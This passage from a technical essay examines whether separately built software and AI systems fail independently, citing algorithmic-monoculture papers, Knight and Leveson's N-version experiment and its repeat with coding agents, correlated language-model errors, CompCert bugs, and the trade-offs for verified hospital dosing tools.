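A shared AI system can do harm without any attack or crash. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) modelled companies that rank job applicants. Even if an algorithm is more accurate than any one company's own judgement, the companies can end up with worse employees overall when they all use it. If the algorithm underrates someone, every company does, whereas a company with its own method might not. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues worried that a shared algorithm could shut the same applicants out of every job.

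Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that critics have exaggerated the danger. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without a job whether or not companies share an algorithm. Take three applicants and two companies that each hire one person, and suppose every ranking is equally likely. With a shared ranking, a given applicant misses out in 2 of 6 cases. With separate rankings, the applicant misses out in 12 of 36, also a third. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

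This reply works for jobs, where one applicant's loss is another's gain, but not for doses, because a wrong dose for one patient doesn't produce a right dose for another. A patient who asks a second hospital to check a prescription would gain little if that hospital used the same tool.

Hedden and Raghavan accept the objection that a shared algorithm wastes information. Several different algorithms can correct each other's mistakes, much as a second doctor can correct the first's. They suggest combining the algorithms into a single system for everyone, which could do at least as well as the separate algorithms, but they aren't sure that this is practical. The combined system would also be harder to verify, because the proof would have to cover the combination.

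### Whether separate designs fail separately

The thousand-site example favored separate designs by assuming that they fail independently. If a tenth of each tool's 1% risk came from a mistake that all the tools shared, the separate designs would have the same 0.1% chance of all failing at once as the shared verified design, and would still have about ten times as many failures on average.

In *N-version programming*, people write several versions of a program separately and a computer takes the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million more.

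The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some students made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which earlier researchers had helped to debug. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to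 the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some had described it inaccurately.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students, using the original specification and asking for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests, and 27 of those then made no errors in a million tests. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the tests, when about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs had failed independently.

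Most of the shared failures came from one geometry problem, deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points are almost in a line, that circle can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs. Part of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounts for more than half of the 387. The worst groups still failed 419 times per million tests, probably because at least two of their programs had made the circle mistake.

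A larger study also found that programs written by language models do not fail independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share of problems with a fully correct program from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30% when all the solutions came from the same model. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

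Using different models may also become less helpful as they improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies.

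Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Hospitals that bought different AI models could therefore still give many of the same patients the wrong dose.

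One exception comes from Csmith, which writes random C programs, runs them through several compilers and looks for disagreements. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, found more than 325 bugs this way but never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suspect the reason is that most bugs are in code that works on a compiler's internal representation of the program, which differs between compilers. Designs that differ this much may fail more independently than a thousand dosing tools that all apply the same medical guidelines.

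None of these experiments can establish how rarely very reliable programs fail together. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA explain that when software must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that separate programs fail independently. A safety case for separate designs would therefore rest on an assumption too, and the evidence against it is fairly strong.

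### Where verified systems fail

Proofs should prevent many of the mistakes that separate programmers share. A formal specification of the interceptor program would define the smallest circle around three points, and nobody could prove that a program that computes the wrong circle meets it. The remaining failures come mostly from the specification, the assumptions and the unverified parts.

Yang and colleagues found flaws in two parts of the CompCert compiler: the front end, which had no proof at the time, and the mathematical model of the processor. The C expression `-1 <= (1 && x)` should be true for any *x*, but CompCert compiled it as false. This bug and five like it were in the front end. CompCert could also produce PowerPC instructions containing a number too large to fit. The proof allowed this because the processor model left out the size limit. The next tool in the chain rejected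 these instructions.

Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no bugs in its verified middle end. Partly because of their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

Verified systems that run on several servers show a similar pattern. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three research prototypes:

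| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The researchers spent more than eight months searching and looked specifically for bugs in the protocols. One of the systems relied on the network to deliver every message exactly once, but the network could deliver a message twice, and the second copy could overwrite newer data. In a hospital, this could make an old dose reappear in a chart after a doctor had corrected it.

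The bugs in the verification tools are especially relevant to common failure because hospitals that buy verified products from different companies might still depend on the same proof checker, processor model or language runtime. The buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, for example, could affect any program that uses that runtime, whatever its developers have proved. Two of the bugs could lead a tool to accept an incorrect program.

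A shared flaw doesn't necessarily cause simultaneous failures, however, because something also has to trigger it everywhere at once:

| Flaw | Who has it | How it is likely to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dosing rule for a rare kidney disease | Every hospital | One patient at a time |
| Unverified code that mishandles certain network messages | Every hospital that uses the code | Possibly everywhere within minutes, if a worm sends them |
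| Program that miscalculates dates after a certain day | Every hospital | Everywhere on that day |
| Wrong permissions in one hospital's setup | One hospital | At that hospital |

The first hospital to notice the flaw in the dosing rule can warn the rest, so a shared design might be safer than a thousand separate tools in which the same flaw has to be found each time. The 0.1% in the example should therefore include only flaws with a shared trigger. Updates are one such trigger, but the developer can control when each hospital receives them. Installing each new version at ten hospitals a week before the others costs far less than a second design, and a fault that shows up within that week reaches ten hospitals instead of 1,000.

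### Two verified versions of one specification

Geer and colleagues' limit of half the market would require at least two designs. Suppose two companies each write and verify a dosing tool from the same specification, and 500 hospitals use each one. Suppose also that flaws that both tools share, such as mistakes in the specification, account for 0.06 percentage points of the 0.1% yearly chance of a common failure, and flaws in one tool's own unverified parts account for the other 0.04.

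The expected number of failures is still one a year. The chance that all 1,000 hospitals fail drops to 0.06%, but there is now a 0.08% chance that half of them do. If twice as many failures cost four times as much, the expected loss falls from 1,000 to

$$0.0006 \times 1000^2 + 0.0008 \times 500^2 = 800$$

A second proof, and a second team to maintain it, would therefore reduce the loss by only a fifth. If losses grew only in proportion to the number of failures, the second proof wouldn't reduce them at all.

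Running both tools at every hospital makes better use of them. If they suggest different doses, a pharmacist decides. A flaw in only one tool then causes a delay rather than a wrong dose, which leaves only the 0.06%. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that worked this way. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 disconnected if two separately written programs disagreed for long enough, and railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if their two programs disagreed. Both systems had a safe response to disagreement, and so does a tool that only suggests doses. A safe response is harder to find for an infusion pump that is keeping a patient alive.

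Reducing the remaining 0.06% requires specifications that differ from one another. Knight and Leveson mention one project in which people wrote two formal specifications independently and checked mathematically that they were consistent before anyone wrote the program. Another project used three specifications, each in a different language, but the same person wrote all of them, so any misunderstanding could easily have ended up in all three.

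The forty hospitals could do something similar quite cheaply. Pharmacists at two of them could each write down the dosing rules, and a solver could search for a patient who would get different doses under the two versions. Once the pharmacists had settled every difference, the hospitals would need only one specification, one program and one proof. AI models could draft the two versions even more cheaply, but drafts from the same model would probably share many gaps. Two pharmacists could also both leave out an exception that everyone in their profession takes for granted, and the solver would find no difference.
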